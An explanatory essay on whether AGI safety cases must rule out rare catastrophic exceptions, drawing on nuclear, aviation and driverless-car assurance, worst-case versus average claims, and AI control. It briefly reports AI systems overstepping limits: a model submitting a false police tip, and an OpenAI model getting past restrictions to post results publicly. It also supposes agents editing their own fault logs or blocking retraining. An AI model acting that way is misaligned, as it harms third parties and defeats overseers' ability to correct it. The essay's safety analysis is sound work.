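# Why a safety case for AGI may need to rule out exceptions, not only show good average behaviour

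## What a safety case claims, and what counts as an exception

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to write one, and the armed forces maintain them for aircraft. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024.

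Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. A safety case would be harder to make for AGI than for a reactor, which has a known fuel and site and a long-studied list of ways to fail. AGI would take almost any request, and it could answer thousands of them well and still cause a disaster on another. Whether a safety case for AGI must rule out such exceptions or can rest on good average behaviour depends on what the case claims.

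### The parts of a case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the top claim. In the paper's example, the yearly chance that an AI system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The argument is a hierarchy of smaller claims that together imply the top one. Evidence, such as test results and expert reviews, supports the claims at the bottom. Scope covers the context of use, such as who has access, which safeguards are running and how long the case stays valid. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

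Newcomers to safety cases tend to leave out the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI template for resting the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence, with no reasoning between the two. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish a measured claim, such as "We ran a million tests and saw no failure", from the useful claim, "The system will not fail in use". Inferring the second from the first requires a theory. Both men have spent decades on the assurance of critical software, and they think AI evaluation lacks such theories.

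A good safety case also records doubts about its own argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out a trial case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. Besides claims, arguments and evidence, the case lists warrants (the conditions on which a step of reasoning depends) and defeaters (findings that would undo a claim). It concludes only that a case for deployment could be made once the specified controls exist and the evidence meets its objectives.

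Accidents drove much of this history. After the 1957 fire in a plutonium pile at Windscale, Parliament passed Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and the government set up a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. In *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the inspectorate's successor, says that it expects a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence, and that its licence conditions require an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people in July 1988. The first of the public inquiry's 106 recommendations was that operators submit a safety case for every installation, according to Thompson and Taylor's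 *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018).

Aviation engineers produce a similar document through a longer process, which Bloomfield and Rushby divide into eight steps. The engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements, check that those requirements cover the hazards, specify the design, verify the implementation and assemble the overall case. Bloomfield and Rushby report that failed verification has caused no accidents in modern aircraft. They trace accidents to the check on requirements, where someone missed or misjudged a hazard. In the Boeing 737 MCAS crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

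A written safety case can miss the hazard too. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but according to *The Nimrod Review* it "missed the key dangers". In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the review, described seven factors that built up over three decades before they combined.

### An engineering assistant and three kinds of claim

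The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a powerful AI engineering assistant, M, which receives a project description x and suggests an action, M(x). The descriptions come from an input distribution D, which specifies how likely each one is. A catastrophe detector C returns 1 if the suggested action would cause large-scale harm, and 0 if not.

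"Catastrophic" here refers strictly to behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is bad but not catastrophic in this sense. Likewise, if M recommends a beam that is too thin, that is an ordinary error. An exception is a description x for which M's output is catastrophic (C(M(x)) = 1), even though M behaves well on almost all other descriptions.

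The Alignment Research Center assumes that running C on every suggestion and blocking the bad ones would take too many resources, and adds that blocking could itself be catastrophic in an emergency with no safe fallback. It also assumes that C has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, but admits that it does not know how to build such a detector. Any claim about C(M(x)) is therefore a claim about the detector's verdict, and a real safety case would need a separate argument that the verdict is right.

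With this notation, a developer could make three claims about M. Let H(x) be the harm, in deaths, from acting on M(x). Let h and ε be small limits, and let S be a stated set of project descriptions.

| Kind of claim | In symbols | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case claim | The mean of H(x) is at most h, for x drawn from D | Frequent moderate harm, or rare harm big enough to lift the mean |
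| Probabilistic bound | P(C(M(x)) = 1) ≤ ε, for x drawn from D | Catastrophic inputs whose combined probability under D exceeds ε |
| Worst-case claim | C(M(x)) = 0 for every x in S | A single x in S with C(M(x)) = 1 |

Suppose M is harmless on every description in S except one, x*. Under D, x* turns up once in ten billion requests, a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. M responds to x* by proposing a design that kills 10,000 people. The expected harm is 10⁻¹⁰ × 10,000, or one millionth of a death per request. If the developer has promised h = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 10⁻⁹, M meets both limits by a factor of ten. The worst-case claim is still false, because x* is in S.

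If someone discovers x* and posts it online, so that one request in a million contains it, the probability of catastrophe rises to 10⁻⁶ and the expected harm to 0.01 deaths per request. Both figures are then a thousand times over the limit, even though D has changed and M has not.

Under certain conditions, one of these claims implies another. If S contains everything that D can produce, the worst-case claim makes the probability of a flagged output exactly zero. An average-case claim implies a probabilistic bound if every catastrophe kills at least some minimum number of people, k. If the mean is at most h deaths per request, the probability of a catastrophe is then at most h/k. With k = 10,000 and h = 10⁻⁵, that is 10⁻⁹ again. Deriving an average-case claim from a probabilistic bound requires a limit on the maximum harm. If the worst outcome is the death of all eight billion people alive,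 a bound of ε = 10⁻⁹ still permits an expected eight deaths per request.

### What "unconstrained" means

A system is unconstrained if nothing reliably limits the inputs it receives, the actions it can take or the goals it may pursue. This is a matter of degree, and some versions of M are more constrained than others.

If M offers a menu of 200 standard footbridges and fills in the dimensions, S has 200 members and the developer can run C on each of them. If M accepts free text, nobody could list the members of S, let alone check each one. If that M also has a budget and can order materials and hire contractors, C has to judge chains of action in the world, not just suggestions that an engineer would read first. An M that works for months towards aims it picked up in training, which its developers cannot fully state, is even less constrained.

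A system's operational domain is the conditions of use for which its developer argues safety. An autopilot that holds altitude has a tightly defined domain, because its engineers can describe the aircraft, the weather and the ways each sensor fails, and trained pilots operate it. The domain of present AI models is much less tightly defined. Buhl and colleagues expect frontier AI safety cases usually to cover systems that are widely released and that many people use in open-ended ways. A developer can try to narrow the domain, but the limit has to hold in practice, so a restriction in the terms of service that users can ignore is not reliable enough.

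### The thesis

A safety case may need to rule out exceptions for three reasons. First, the domain of an unconstrained system is open, so nobody can list every situation in which it must behave well, and the distribution of inputs in testing may differ from the one in the world. Second, a single failure may be irreversible, and good behaviour elsewhere cannot make up for it. Third, optimisation does not sample failures at random. A user who wants a forbidden design searches for the wording that produces it, and a capable system that searches for plans may come across gaps in its own safeguards. How rarely a failure-causing input appears in the test distribution is therefore a poor guide to how often a user or the system will reach it.

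If all three steps hold, a claim about average behaviour over D does not rule out the failures that matter most. The developer needs either a worst-case claim or a probabilistic bound that still holds when D shifts and when someone is searching for failures.

Two papers make versions of this argument. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) holds that more capable systems are better at finding rare failure modes, and calls average-case analysis "a dangerous comfort" where one failure could be existential. It says this to defend its own worst-case mathematics and does not measure anything, so the claim about more capable systems needs evidence from elsewhere. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes a weaker demand, that alignment research must bound the probability and size of the worst outcomes, much as nuclear regulators require layered defences and an explicit analysis of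 uncertainty. A developer could provide such probabilistic bounds without proving that there are no exceptions.

Bloomfield and Rushby, by contrast, want companies to study representative applications as well as worst cases, because minor harms can become intolerable when a system repeats them at vast scale, and because society can recover from some losses. If a harm is recoverable, the second step fails and an average-case claim may be adequate. The thesis is about catastrophic exceptions, but a complete safety case would also have to address everyday harm.

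### Two readings of "exclude"

"Exclude exceptions" can mean proving that they are impossible, or giving strong support for the claim that their probability is very small. Nuclear engineers call both "practical elimination". The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2024 guide, *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, applies the term to accident sequences that would cause a large or early release of radioactivity and that operators could not reasonably mitigate. Designers must show that such a sequence is physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely.

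The IAEA prefers designers to show that an event sequence is impossible, but acknowledges that they can do so only in very specific cases. The demonstration may not rely on active components or operator actions. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil reactor, which cannot explode like an atomic bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. They consider this much stronger than a calculation that a core with enough such material would very rarely reach the wrong configuration. Where designers argue from low probability, the IAEA does not accept meeting a numerical target as sufficient and also expects engineering analysis. The combined frequency of all the sequences has to stay within any target that applies.

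Aviation also combines the two. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulation *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one that is not expected to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type. Engineers often express this as a probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that limit, the expected number of such failures in 100 million flight hours is 0.1. Aviation rules also forbid designs in which a single fault could cause a catastrophe. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) extends that rule to structural parts within systems. For most of these parts, a manufacturer cannot assume that meeting the damage-tolerance standard means the part will never fail.

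The two readings require different work for M. To show impossibility, a developer needs a specification of what M must not do, a stated set S and a proof that covers every member of S. The proof needs no D, but it is of little use if S leaves out the descriptions that people actually send, or if C misjudges them. To show a very small probability, the developer needs a D that resembles real use, a figure for ε and good reasons to believe that figure.

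Those grounds can matter more than ε. Bloomfield and Rushby say a safety case should yield a judgment of how safe the system is and of how confident anyone can be in that assessment. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in an argument that M fails at most once in a billion requests, and would expect one failure in a thousand if the argument were wrong. Their overall estimate of the failure rate is then about 0.05 × 10⁻³, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is fifty thousand times the claimed bound. Reducing ε further would barely change this estimate. The same calculation applies to a proof, since reviewers may doubt its assumptions.

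A safety case also depends on what counts as a small enough risk. Risk assessors usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, but Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of existential catastrophe appears to be infinite, so even a negligible probability dominates the calculation. They fall back on a principle from British safety law that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the developer keeps reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. The principle does not supply a value for ε, so somebody still has to decide whether to accept the risk that remains.

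## Why a general system has no ready-made boundary

Before anyone can accept a remaining risk, they need to know what the system is and where people will use it. Safety engineers therefore start by drawing a line between the system and its environment and stating the operational domain. They then list the hazards within that domain, derive safety requirements from those hazards and test the system against the requirements. An engineer can complete every step for an autopilot that holds altitude, but lacks something needed for each step when the system is an AI that accepts any request and can use any tool.

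### Drawing the line

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, compares the first step of a safety case to drawing a border on a big causal diagram. The parts of the world that the designer controls usually go inside the border, and everything else is the environment. The safety argument leaves out risks the designer is responsible for if the border is too tight, and makes the designer answer for risks they cannot control if it is too wide.

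The boundary for the autopilot includes the flight computer and its sensors but not the weather or other aircraft. It is harder to draw a boundary around the engineering assistant M. *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* (Autio, 2026) lists several things "the agent" could mean: the model's weights, one running instance, the model together with its memory and tools, or a whole cluster of instances that communicate. A boundary around the weights alone leaves out the purchasing account through which M orders steel. A boundary that includes the tools has to change whenever a customer connects a new one. If M can write and run its own programs, it adds to the system as it works.

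Mistakes in drawing a system's boundary have contributed to disasters. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish component failures, in which a part breaks, from system failures, in which parts that work as required interact in unexpected ways. Their examples of system failure include Three Mile Island, the crash of Air France flight 447 and the banking collapse of 2008, although some of these began with a broken part. They say such failures often happen because engineers drew the boundary around the machine and its operators and overlooked the organisations and society beyond.

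Bloomfield and Rushby think AI makes this mistake easier to make, because a system that handles ordinary language becomes more deeply embedded in people's work than its designers may notice. They cite Jatho and colleagues, who examined two machine learning systems using a hazard analysis method designed to look beyond broken parts. One system monitored drug prescriptions and the other recognised faces for criminal justice. Although each had only one job, the team found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

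AI companies face the same difficulty with the agents they use themselves. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a company whose agents write code, do research and manage infrastructure has created a system that includes the developers who prompt and oversee them. Any analysis still needs a boundary, and the paper includes ordinary software and security faults only where they could plausibly contribute to a loss of control.

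Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), propose dividing a deployment into subsystems, such as an agent together with a classifier that monitors its outputs. The developer first argues that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, and then that interactions between them are unlikely to cause one either. Ten subsystems form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, not counting groups of three or more. A developer could reduce the number of pairs to examine by arguing that most behave alike, but would then have to support that claim too.

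Long argues that anyone who applies safety engineering to a highly capable AI system immediately runs into the open questions of agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason. *embedded agency as a lens on llm systems* takes up one of these questions, which arises because classical theory treats an agent as separate from the world it reasons about, whereas a real agent is part of that world. Unlike an autopilot, an agent with access to a company's servers might be able to edit its own fault log, and the log would then no longer be an independent check on the agent.

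But engineers have always decided where to draw boundaries without a theory of agency, and a company could do the same for M. The company would then have to make sure that M's own actions did not shift the boundary.

### From the domain to a list of hazards

Stating an operational domain makes the later steps manageable because it excludes some situations. Long describes two customary exclusions. Engineers ignore contrived scenarios that the system wasn't designed for, so an autopilot's designers need not ask how it would behave under water. They also usually leave out adversarial use and consider only harm from intended use. But if M's intended use is to answer whatever people ask, a contrived request still falls within the domain, and a malicious request may look just like an honest one.

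Driverless cars raise a milder version of the problem. Koopman and Widen (2024) write in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that industry safety standards concentrate on specifically identified hazards and assume that a person supervises the vehicle. Removing the driver greatly widens the range of safety concerns, especially on open roads. Koopman (2024), a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, lists tasks that must then be reassigned, including handling surprises and enforcing the operational limits. A robotaxi that is not meant to operate in heavy snow needs a way to detect it and pull over. Snow has physical signs, but M might receive identically worded requests for a pressure vessel from a brewer and from someone building a bomb.

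Without a clear domain, the list of hazards has no natural end. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and Feakins and colleagues say it is currently unclear which hazardous events a frontier AI developer should identify. Clymer and colleagues count catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Buhl and colleagues include more, such as a model's ability to help someone create a weapon. Feakins and colleagues give the example of goal misspecification, in which a developer trains a system towards the wrong goal. They ask whether this becomes a hazardous event only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, or only when the system is superintelligent and scheming, and who decides.

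People who try to anticipate what could go wrong can still leave an everyday action off a list of prohibitions, as a small incident at Anthropic shows. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5, which was far from AGI, was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved killing and included a Philadelphia police tip form. The model used the form to submit a false account of having seen someone "matching the description" near the scene. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators, and no one was harmed. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting a form.

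Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, reject the idea that runaway agents bring an endless list of risks. They propose that developers and governments identify specific risks and defend against each one, starting with cyberattacks, then biological risks and military AI. This approach suits a safety case that covers only catastrophes, which can leave out lesser harms such as false police tips. It also gives engineers specific problems to work on.

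A claim that no catastrophic exception exists also requires an argument that the list of possible exceptions is complete. Even people who have thought carefully about the subject can leave something out. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their original essay on AI as a normal technology paid too little attention to safety risks during development and evaluation, before companies release a model.

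### Requirements and tests

Each hazard should lead to a requirement that someone can check. If a faulty airspeed sensor could make an autopilot dive, the engineers can require the autopilot to compare two sensors and hand over control when the readings differ by more than a set amount. A comparable requirement for M might be never to help anyone cause mass harm. No instrument can measure whether M meets that requirement, and two reviewers could disagree about whether a particular answer breaks it.

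Feakins and colleagues consider setting such requirements one of the most significant challenges in making safety cases for advanced AI. Engineers in other industries start from established regulations and standards, which frontier AI does not yet have. Carmakers, for example, can use the integrity levels in ISO 26262. AI companies have set security levels for their own models under voluntary commitments, and Feakins and colleagues suggest industry standards for the hazards those levels are meant to address.

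The lack of clear requirements also weakens the defences around a model. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish fault avoidance (building a system without faults) from fault tolerance (catching an error before it causes a failure). They think adequate fault avoidance is currently infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a system's behaviour by experiment and cannot see how it works inside. They therefore rely mainly on fault tolerance, but a monitor can catch an error only if someone has defined what counts as one.

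Testing cannot make up for the earlier gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby say that for the computer-controlled systems that set the standard in safety engineering, engineers typically have to show less than one failure in a billion demands. Engineers do this by combining tests with a nearly complete understanding of how the system works and what its hazards are. Feakins and colleagues similarly say that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, not only because the test planes did not crash. Without that understanding, a developer has to hope that the tests included the situations that matter.

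### The heavy tail of surprises

Driving is a much narrower task than answering any request a user might make, but it still produces more kinds of surprises than testers can expect to encounter. Koopman (2018) explains in *Software Risk and Autonomy* why this could limit what road testing achieves.

Suppose there are K equally likely kinds of surprise, and a test fleet meets n surprises. The chance that it never meets a particular kind is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. With 10 kinds and 100 encounters, that chance is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, so the testers have almost certainly seen all 10 kinds. With 100,000 kinds and 10,000 encounters, it is about 90.5%, so roughly nine in ten kinds remain unseen despite a hundred times as many encounters. Because all kinds are equally likely, there is about a 90% chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind.

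In Koopman's example, a critical mishap should happen no more than once in 100 million miles. He suggests about a billion miles of testing, or roughly 25 round trips on every road in the world. He then assumes that a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each turns up about ten times during the test, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the test reveals only about 1% of them, and fixing those lengthens the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million. To see 99% of the kinds, the fleet would need to drive about 460 billion miles.

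Real surprises are not equally likely. Koopman suggests that their distribution has a heavy tail, with some common events that testers soon meet and a great many rare ones that together still matter. Testing would then bring quick gains at first and very slow ones later. He warned in a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), that a heavy tail could defeat the simple method of test-driving a vehicle, finding failures and fixing them. He did not claim to have measured the tail, and the slide that introduces it has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

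The benefit of each repair depends on how far it generalises. In Koopman's example, fixing one kind of surprise does not fix any others. Suppose instead that the 100,000 kinds fall into 1,000 equally likely families and that one fix deals with a whole family. A billion miles would then leave only 37% of the families unseen, and the distance between surprises would rise to about 2.7 million miles. Koopman accepts in the blog post that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situation will help. A general AI system might also generalise better than the driving software of 2018, but its developer would need evidence that it does so on dangerous cases, where a repair that works for one wording may fail for another.

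Recent experience with robotaxis supports both sides. Waymo and Zoox are expanding to new markets, so rare, unexpected situations have not prevented companies from offering a service. But Russell Ong of iMerit told Tech Brew (2026) that many executives would be comfortable if the bar were 99.9%, while many traditional carmakers had learned it was "closer to 99.997%". iMerit labels edge-case data for clients, so he has an interest in describing the problem as hard. The same article notes that some problems, such as Waymo's difficulties around school buses, arise in situations too common to count as edge cases.

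In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman still thinks edge cases decide whether driverless cars are safe. He sees remote assistance as the fallback and says the industry needs to take seriously how well it works. A remote operator can help a car that has stopped because it cannot work out what to do. M would need similar help before it sent an order or a design, and it would have to detect when it needed that help.

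### Bounding the deployment instead

A company that cannot bound a model can still limit its deployment by deciding which tools the model may use, what permissions it has, how long it runs and which subjects it covers. The safety case then concerns the model inside those limits.

Koopman's slides describe a version of this for vehicles. An untrusted "doer" handles the normal driving and can use machine learning. A "checker", written as simple conventional software, holds a description of the safe region and triggers a safety response if the vehicle leaves it. Only the checker is responsible for safety, so only it has to meet a high standard. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend building such guards in layers. They say layered guards can provide strong assurance for a whole system with few assumptions about the AI inside it.

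Keeping the checker simple makes the system somewhat less useful. Koopman would have engineers describe a region smaller than the true safe one, so the vehicle will sometimes stop when it could safely have gone on. A checker for M might approve only footbridges shorter than 20 metres, built from a fixed list of steel sections. It would reject many sound bridges and every request for anything other than a bridge.

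Restricting an agent's tools can make the problem much smaller. An agent that chooses among 20 tools for ten steps has 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about ten trillion. With four tools and three steps it has 64, and an engineer could examine each one. But these counts leave out what the agent types into each tool, and some tools are much broader than others. A web browser gives access to whatever other people have put online, including police tip forms.

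Permissions are easier to enforce, because conventional software can apply them without understanding what the agent is doing. A payment system can refuse any order above £500, and a database can allow reading but not writing. Blocking all outgoing forms would have stopped the false police tip, but it would also have stopped the model from booking a table or replying to a customer, the sorts of job people want an agent to do.

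A time limit reduces how much an agent can do before someone looks at the result. It also rules out the long projects where a capable agent would be most valuable, unless users carry the output of one session into the next. If they do, the task is as long as before, and someone has to check the whole series of sessions.

Limits on subject matter are the hardest to enforce. Feakins and colleagues say that a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons comes from its training data, and that developers cannot fully design it out because there is so much data. Further training on human preferences reduces harmful answers but leaves a risk of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Developers can add a filter, but interpreting requests usually takes another AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby see the same difficulty in self-driving cars, whose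 guards often need AI to perceive the road. They propose putting simpler guards around the complex ones until the last layer is conventional software. It is easier to imagine such software checking a braking distance than determining what a pressure vessel is for.

All these limits must also hold when the system inside them is good at finding ways out. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their essay after incidents in 2026 in which AI agents at OpenAI got past restrictions during evaluations. They conclude that companies will gain more from additional investment in controlling agents than in alignment, which aims to give a model the right goals. They say known control methods would have prevented the most prominent incident. But they also call the control of increasingly capable agents an unsolved problem, and they expect control to keep up with their capabilities only if companies invest enough.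 They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. A safety case that relies on a boundary therefore needs evidence that the boundary can withstand this particular system and that the company keeps it in place.

Limiting a model's deployment works best when the result resembles an ordinary narrow product. A developer could make a good safety case for M as a designer of short footbridges, with an engineer approving each drawing. That case would not cover a customer who gave M a budget and a way to contact a contractor. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept some recoverable failures in new technology as a way of learning. For irreversible harms, they would use near misses as early warnings, so that people can impose controls before a system reaches a critical stage of development or deployment.

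## How capability and scale make rare failures matter

People can rely on learning from an AI system's failures if they can correct it before it does much damage. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses this condition to define a low-stakes setting, in which any small number of decisions matters little. People then care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain the system. In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions, or even one, can do serious damage.

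### When average behaviour is enough

Suppose the engineering assistant M makes T successive decisions. For decision t, let U[t](y) be the total value people can expect if M produces the output y and from then on behaves like an aligned system. Let ρ be the most that U[t] can differ between any two outputs, which limits the damage from one decision. Let k be the retraining delay, so that by the time M makes decision t + k, its developer has trained it on everything up to decision t. Christiano's target is to keep M's total loss compared with an aligned system to O(ρk√T), meaning at most some constant times ρk√T.

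Take that constant to be 1, and suppose that M approves small purchases. If one decision can lose at most £10 and retraining lags by 100 decisions, the limit for a million decisions is 10 × 100 × 1,000, or £1 million, which is £1 per decision. For 100 million decisions the limit is £10 million, or 10p per decision. As the number of decisions grows, the average loss shrinks towards zero even though the total keeps rising.

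The argument for the bound is easiest to follow when k = 1. Let y[t] be M's output and y*[t] the output of an aligned system. M's loss at step t is U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]). The second term assumes aligned behaviour from step t + 1 onwards, so it equals U[t+1](y*[t+1]), the first term of the next step's loss. When we add the losses from all the steps, these terms cancel and leave the value of aligned behaviour throughout minus the value M actually achieved. This difference is the total loss, so a training method that keeps the sum small meets the target.

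Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, provably keeps the sum within such a limit when the function it minimises is convex, or bowl-shaped. The functions for neural networks are not convex, but Christiano expected something similar to hold for them, based on a heuristic argument and the experiments he knew of. He also began by assuming that the developer could calculate U exactly, which nobody can, because it takes years to find out whether some decisions were good or bad.

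If the bound holds, the developer doesn't have to anticipate every awkward input. When customers start sending M a new kind of request, M may handle those requests badly for a while, but retraining on them corrects it, and the losses in the meantime are small. Even so, a low-stakes system can be harmful. Christiano imagined a world in which every big change takes thousands of small steps, where AI could still do enormous damage if people did not understand what the steps were adding up to.

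The reasoning fails if M can make an irreversible decision, because ρ is then as large as the total amount at stake. If ρ is £10 billion, the limit for a million decisions is £1 quadrillion, so M could bankrupt its owner without exceeding it, and retraining would come only after the loss.

The bound also fails if M can corrupt its training data or stop people from retraining it, because k then has no limit. The total loss over T decisions cannot exceed ρT, so the bound adds information only when k is below √T, which is 1,000 for a million decisions. If M blocked retraining halfway through those million decisions, it would make the remaining 500,000 without correction.

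### What capability and scale change

A more capable system can do more damage each time it fails. A bad answer from a system that sizes beams might force a redesign, but a failure in one that runs a chemical plant could poison a town.

More capable models also have more opportunities to fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only on Slack, but after an hour it got past its restrictions and posted them on the contest's public page. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task, so their lack of persistence had worked as a safeguard.

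Failures can also become harder to undo. OpenAI quickly closed the public entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. Although nobody came to harm, the information could not be withdrawn. A system that acts faster than its supervisors, or that can interfere with them, leaves less time to undo a worse mistake.

These effects multiply. Suppose M takes n actions a year, each with a probability p of failing. Let u be the chance that nobody reverses a failure in time, and D the damage if nobody does. Ignoring losses from failures that people reverse, the expected annual loss is npuD. With 1,000 actions, a failure rate of one in a million, a 1% chance that a failure isn't reversed in time and damage of £10 million, the expected loss is £100 a year. If a stronger M takes ten times as many actions, and its failures do ten times the damage and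 are ten times as likely not to be reversed in time, the expected loss rises to £100,000. The failure rate would have to fall to one in a billion to bring it back to £100. A stronger M might well fail less often, and it might help people build better monitors. Whether it is more dangerous overall depends on whether those gains offset the increases.

Wider use leads to more failures even if the model doesn't change. If each use fails with probability p, the expected number of failures in n uses is np. At one failure per million uses, a firm that consults the model 1,000 times a year can expect about one failure in a thousand years, while a service that handles a billion requests a day can expect about 1,000 failures every day. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 63% when np is 1 and 95% when np is 3.

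However, copies of the same model share the same flaws, so they may fail at the same time. The expected number of failures is still np, but a thousand failures in one afternoon could overwhelm people who would have coped with one a day.

Risk also accumulates over time. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) ask what it would take for humanity to live alongside extremely powerful AI for thousands of years, and argue that small risks add up unless they are perfectly correlated. A yearly risk of one in 1,000 leaves only a 5% chance of surviving 3,000 years. A 90% chance requires a yearly risk below about one in 28,000. But if the risk is 1% in the first decade and halves every decade after that, the total never exceeds 2%.

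### A better record and a worse average

Rare failures can also make the more dangerous of two systems look safer. Suppose a developer tests systems A and B 10,000 times each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Cost of a failure | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| True mean cost per use | 0.01 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures in 10,000 tests | Practically zero | About 99% |
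| Mean cost in a typical set of tests | About 0.01 | 0 |

B costs a hundred times as much as A on average, but 99 developers in 100 would see no failures and estimate its mean cost as 0. The hundredth would see one failure and estimate 100, which is a hundred times too high. The estimates average to the correct value of 1, so the method is unbiased, but it gives every developer a badly wrong answer.

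A true average includes exceptions, each weighted by its probability and severity, but an observed average usually misses them. A claim about the true average is therefore strong enough in principle. If the limit on mean harm were 0.1, A would meet it and B would not. But the claim is hard to get evidence for, because 10,000 tests without a failure barely distinguish B from a system that never fails. The developer would need about 693,000 tests for an even chance of seeing B fail at least once.

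Even the true average can be misleading when a failure is irreversible. A company might survive losing one unit a million times but not losing a million units at once, although the total is the same. A's developer can also retrain it after the first few failures, having lost only a few units, whereas B's developer may discover the flaw only by losing a million.

### Whether safety work makes the eventual failure worse

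A good record may also encourage developers to build more powerful systems. In *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?* (2025), Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that some safety measures could increase the danger for this reason. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her falling, so with it she would probably die instead of breaking bones.

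The AI version of the argument has four premises. The first is that a safety failure is certain to happen. The second is that the more powerful people expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse they should expect the outcome to be. The third is that safety measures raise the expected power of AI at that point, and the fourth is that people should not do what they expect to make things worse. Cappelen and colleagues count any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths as a failure. They do not object to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't obviously become more dangerous over time.

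A safety case that rests on average behaviour might allow a company to deploy a model, and then a stronger one, while the same rare failure remained in both.

The paper defends its premise that failure is certain, although the premise assumes that safety work cannot achieve its purpose. A commenter on a forum post about the paper asked whether the argument was "just assuming the conclusion". The paper's reasons are that safety measures depend on people, rules and devices, whose reliability has a realistic limit, and that near-perfect safety takes fine control, which doing damage does not require. It also argues that even if AI improved safety as fast as it increased the danger, the balance between them would fluctuate, and a later lapse would do more harm.

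These reasons to expect failure are not conclusive. Several safeguards together can be more reliable than any one of them. Three independent checks that each miss one failure in 100 would together miss one in a million. But if all three shared a weakness, they might together miss nearly one in 100.

Comparing first failures is a bigger problem for the argument. Cappelen and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first attack will then be larger. They agree, but reply that with AI nobody can be so sure that later disasters will happen anyway, because an early one might lead people to prevent them.

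Their conclusion therefore depends on how people respond to an early accident. Suppose an early accident would kill 10,000 people and a later one a million. Without safety work, the early accident happens and, with probability s, prompts people to prevent the later one. Otherwise, the later one happens too. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 + (1 − s) × 1,000,000. With safety work, only the later accident can happen, with probability q, so the expected number is q × 1,000,000. Safety work reduces expected deaths if q is less than 1.01 − s.

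If an early accident always led people to prevent the later disaster, safety work would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of that disaster below 1%. If the accident led them to prevent it half the time, the threshold would be 51%. If it never did, safety work would save 10,000 lives even if the later disaster were certain.

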